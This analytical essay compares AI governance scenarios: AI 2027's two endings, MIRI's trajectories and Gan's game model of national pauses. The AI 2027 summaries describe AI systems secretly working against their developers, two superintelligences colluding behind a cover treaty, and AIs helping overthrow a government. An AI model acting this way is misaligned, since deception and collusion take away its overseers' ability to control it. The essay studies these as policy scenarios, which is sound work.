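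A formal model such as Gan's uses equations instead of a story. Anyone can change one number and work out the new result, which is hard to do with a story. But the equations cover only what the modeller chose to include, and the numbers may be guesses.

### Writing a policy out year by year

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how writing a story can test a policy. After each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone is failing to act in their own interest for no good reason. For example, many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, and the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do next. If China is a year behind, the goal of winning leaves open whether the United States would sabotage China's programme, threaten war, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then face a Chinese AGI.

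The method also changed Plan A. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could do all the work of human programmers, but noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities to match.

A detailed story can also mislead, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. Suppose a plan needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plan has only an 11% chance of working, even though each step is likely. Readers also can't tell which steps the writers doubt, because a story shows only one outcome at each point.

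A reader of the essay objected that governments do not reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and changing export controls. The AI Futures Project accepts that people make mistakes, but wants a story to explain why they make them. That requirement is reasonable for a recommendation, but a forecast that allows only well-explained mistakes will probably make governments look too sensible.

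### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. China has stolen an earlier OpenBrain model and is two months behind; a year earlier, it was six months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. The evidence is inconclusive, and the company leaders and officials who must decide what to do would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

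In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after AI first matched the best programmers, and humanity dies out.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 in October to slow down, although China has promised nothing. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and China catches up by December. Meanwhile, the US government has shut down the projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and had most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent.

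The two governments discuss a deal in December but don't reach one. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if the United States refuses. Engineers on both sides think inspectors could verify an agreement, but neither government fully trusts the technology or wants to be seen giving in.

By January, OpenBrain has a model that is readable and aligned. The company regains the lead with its extra compute, while American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

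In July, DeepCent's misaligned superintelligence secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI accepts. Together they design a third AI to enforce the bargain, and they give the two governments a treaty that looks like ordinary arms control. In 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

The slowdown ending therefore shows a country slowing down without a treaty, but it is poor evidence that governments could agree on one later. The humans at first fail to reach a deal, and the treaty they eventually sign is a cover for a bargain between AI systems. The ending also depends on solving alignment in about three months. AI 2027 calls its alignment assumptions optimistic and does not recommend many of the choices in either ending.

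A later variation, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind. If OpenBrain slowed alone, another American company could take the lead within weeks, so the government would have to restrain all three.

### How the forecast has fared

Kokotajlo's record is better than that of most forecasters. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that predicted sweeping export controls on chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, although he helped write that scenario.

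The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has advanced at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario had China about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the seven months that the group's preferred measure showed. But it also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them most of its new chips, and there is no sign of that. The group expected leading American companies to be safe from major criminal hackers by now, and doubts that they are. If China is less committed to a race than the scenario assumed, the United States has more room to slow down, though weak security reduces that room.

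The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, the start of the takeoff, have changed a lot. At the end of 2025, a new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within about three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Some of this movement reflects how sensitive the model is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the group's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If a treaty took three years to negotiate, it would come too late in the first case and almost twenty years early in the second. Inspection technology would be useful in both cases, which is a good reason to develop it now.

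### Four trajectories from MIRI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, favour an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Under their proposal, governments could build the off switch before agreeing on when to use it, and would eventually use it to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades.

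The other three trajectories are:

- a US National Project, in which the government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide
- Light-Touch, in which private companies continue much as they do now
- Threat of Sabotage, in which countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt dangerous projects

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under Threat of Sabotage, and high under the other two scenarios. They rate the risk of war as high under both the National Project and Threat of Sabotage. The ratings for a halt assume that it succeeds, but governments also have to consider a failed attempt, which could be much worse.

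They prefer a worldwide halt, but they think a pause by the United States alone might be enough at first if the American lead is large enough. It would allow time for negotiations and show other governments that the United States was serious. If the lead is small, they think China has to take part from the beginning.

The National Project needs the most things to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war, align the AI, turn its technical lead into control over its rivals, and prevent anyone from using that power to end democracy at home. Threat of Sabotage needs fewer, but it has the awkward requirement that security be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

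### What governments want in a formal model

Each payoff in Gan's game is a government's chance of survival multiplied by the value of what it would then have, minus costs. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the future is worth another 4. Countries that pause together share control equally, with a 90% chance of survival and costs of 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out undetected gets all the control, with an 80% chance of survival and costs of 0.8, so it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

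The temptation to cheat depends heavily on how much control is worth, and Gan has no evidence for the figure of 4. Under the same formulas, if control is worth less than 2, each country does better by pausing whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement. Between 2 and about 2.7 the game is chicken, and above that it is a prisoner's dilemma. So a government that mainly wants to survive may not need a treaty, but one that badly wants to dominate will keep a treaty only if it fears being caught.

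Even with good monitoring, both governments in this game will race if each expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2027*, the talks of December 2027 fail for a similar reason. The engineers consider a deal workable, but the governments do not trust each other to keep it.

### The scenarios side by side

The table compares these scenarios with *AI 2040* and the two versions of 2028 that Anthropic published. A dash means the scenario does not depend on that point.

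| Scenario | Who slows | American lead | Takeoff at full speed or as told | How hard alignment is | Does the first arrival end the danger? | Enforcement | Is an agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Nobody | 2 months | 9 months | Too hard at full speed | No, it causes the catastrophe | None | – |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | One US company, under government oversight | 2 months, lost and regained | 13 months | About 3 months' work | No | Chips that run only approved AI | Not to slow down, but to end the rivalry |
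| *AI 2040* | US and China, then most countries | US ahead, then shares its lead | 2 months from expert level to superintelligence without a deal, 5 years with one | Years of work, with help from expert-level AI | No | Inspections and chip counts | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2028, tight controls | China, for lack of chips | 12–24 months | – | – | – | Effective export controls | No |
| Anthropic's 2028, loose controls | Nobody | A few months | – | – | – | Leaky export controls | No |
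| Halt, from Barnett and Scher | Everyone | Matters for a first, domestic pause | – | Perhaps decades of work | No | Worldwide monitoring | Yes, except at the very start |
| US National Project | Rivals, under American pressure | Has to be large | Fast, through automated AI research | Has to succeed during the race | Yes, if the US can stop every rival | American power | No |
| Threat of Sabotage | All major powers, out of fear | – | Slow while the threats work | Unsolved | No | Spying and sabotage | Perhaps, to keep it stable |
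| Gan's model | The leader alone, or both countries | 6 months | 18 months | A year of research cuts later danger by 64% | Tested both ways | Monitoring of varying strength | For pauses longer than about 12 months |

The scenarios that require an agreement are the ones in which alignment takes years. The length of the lead is a weaker guide, because some scenarios with a six-month lead require an agreement and others don't. Anthropic's two scenarios need no agreement largely because they are about who should lead, and neither involves slowing the frontier as a whole.

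### More time for alignment, or a longer lead

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs about three months to produce an aligned model but has only a two-month lead. With the seven-month lead that the group measured in 2026, OpenBrain could probably have finished while still ahead, without taking over its competitors' compute. If alignment had taken a year, even a seven-month lead would have been too short unless China's progress slowed when it had less to copy.

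By Gan's figures, one country's researchers would need about 3.2 years of ordinary safety work before the takeoff to cut that country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 5%, and about 4.8 years to cut it to 1%. The figures don't include the danger from the rival country or any danger during the wait.

With only twelve months before the follower catches up, Gan's leader could reach 5% without an agreement if safety research went a little more than three times as fast, perhaps with help from AI. If research went at its ordinary speed, the leader would need an agreement or a much longer lead.

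These calculations assume that researchers use the time well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a good five-year slowdown could reduce the danger far more than a ten-year one that came too early and included little safety work. A badly run pause could even leave a country worse off, with a smaller lead and less political support for another pause.

### A faster or slower takeoff

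The AI Futures Project has used a takeoff of nine months in *AI 2027* and eighteen months in its example of American regulation, but it does not rule out a much longer one. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 40% chance that it takes three years or more.

The range is wide because nobody knows whether each improvement in AI will make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI's contribution to research has to double five times, and the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, roughly as in the model behind *AI 2027*, all five take about eight months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, they take about 22 months. The newer model's median case matches the slower path if nothing improves except AI's judgement about which experiments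 to run. More chips and better coding would shorten the doublings. In 38% of the model's runs, each doubling is faster than the last even without those two improvements.

The group has since made very fast takeoffs somewhat less likely in its model, because companies need time to train new AI systems before they benefit from better methods. One of its forecasters also thinks a takeoff of more than five years is quite unlikely, since AI would probably speed up the production of chips.

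A short pause by one country matters more in a fast takeoff, since twelve extra months more than double the length of a nine-month takeoff but lengthen a three-year one by only a third. A rival that is six months behind and moves at the same speed is also only three months into a nine-month takeoff when the leader finishes, but thirty months into a three-year one, when its own AI may already be dangerous.

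A fast takeoff also leaves little time to negotiate. The talks in *AI 2027* take place in December 2027, the month in which superintelligence would have arrived if development had continued at full speed. In a takeoff of three years or more, governments would have more need of a deal, and they could see the danger growing while they still had time to reach one.

The reason for a slow takeoff also matters. If AI can improve itself only when companies add more chips, an agreement to limit chips would slow it directly. If better methods are enough for AI to improve itself, a project could keep advancing on the chips it already has, and inspectors would have to monitor how those chips were used.

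### What happens after the first arrival

In Gan's model, the case for acting alone depends mostly on whether the first country to finish can make its rival's AI harmless. *AI 2027* shows why that is doubtful. An aligned American superintelligence exists by April 2028, but DeepCent's misaligned one is running by June, advising the Chinese government and helping build up its military. The Americans warn their Chinese counterparts, who suspect a trick. The danger ends only because the American AI is stronger and DeepCent's is willing to bargain.

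Under the US National Project, the United States would use force to disable other projects. If it could safely disable all of them, it would not need an agreement, but its rivals might go to war before it could. A country unwilling to use force would have to rely on a deal, or on its rivals choosing to make their own AI safe.

### Weaker enforcement

*AI 2027* considers what would happen if China hid some chips after both countries had agreed to switch theirs off. It assumes that a hidden data centre with 5% of the original compute would do research roughly 5% as fast. A takeoff that would otherwise have taken eighteen months would then take about thirty years, so a decade-long pause would be fairly safe from cheating.

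If inspectors missed 5% of the chips, under Gan's square-root rule the hidden data centre would instead work at about 22% of the original speed and finish in less than seven years. A ten-year halt would then fail, though a three-year halt might still succeed. Better inspections would help in both cases, but how good they need to be depends on how the speed of AI research changes with the number of chips, which nobody has settled.

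Weak enforcement makes long agreements less reliable, which reduces the advantage of a treaty over domestic rules, but it does not make a slowdown by one country safer. If monitoring were so poor that a deal would last only a year, the United States might gain nearly as much time by slowing down alone.

### The odds of a deal

*AI 2027* treated a government agreement in time as unlikely, and its authors are still doubtful. Axios quotes Larsen as saying that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". The published odds of Plan A are 3–15% from five of its authors and 5–20% in Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, well below the 25–50% for a race at nearly full speed.

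These estimates are personal judgements about a demanding deal that lasts for years. A six-month joint pause would require less of both governments and is probably more likely. The estimates date from July 2026. Since then the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI, which is mildly encouraging, but Trump has repeatedly refused to slow down.

The odds of each scenario also matter to campaigners deciding where to put their effort. On Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than in a near-full-speed race, and 20 points higher under strong American regulation than in the race. Shifting ten points of probability from the race to Plan A would therefore raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points, while shifting them to American regulation would raise it by 2 points. Campaigning for a treaty is the better use of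 effort if it shifts more than about 43% as much probability away from the race as the same effort spent campaigning for domestic rules would.

Kokotajlo's revised order, with American regulation first and a deal later if China races ahead, makes that choice less stark. If domestic rules make a deal more likely, as he hopes, work on the rules also helps bring about a deal. But the rules would make a deal less likely if Americans came to believe that regulation had already solved the problem.
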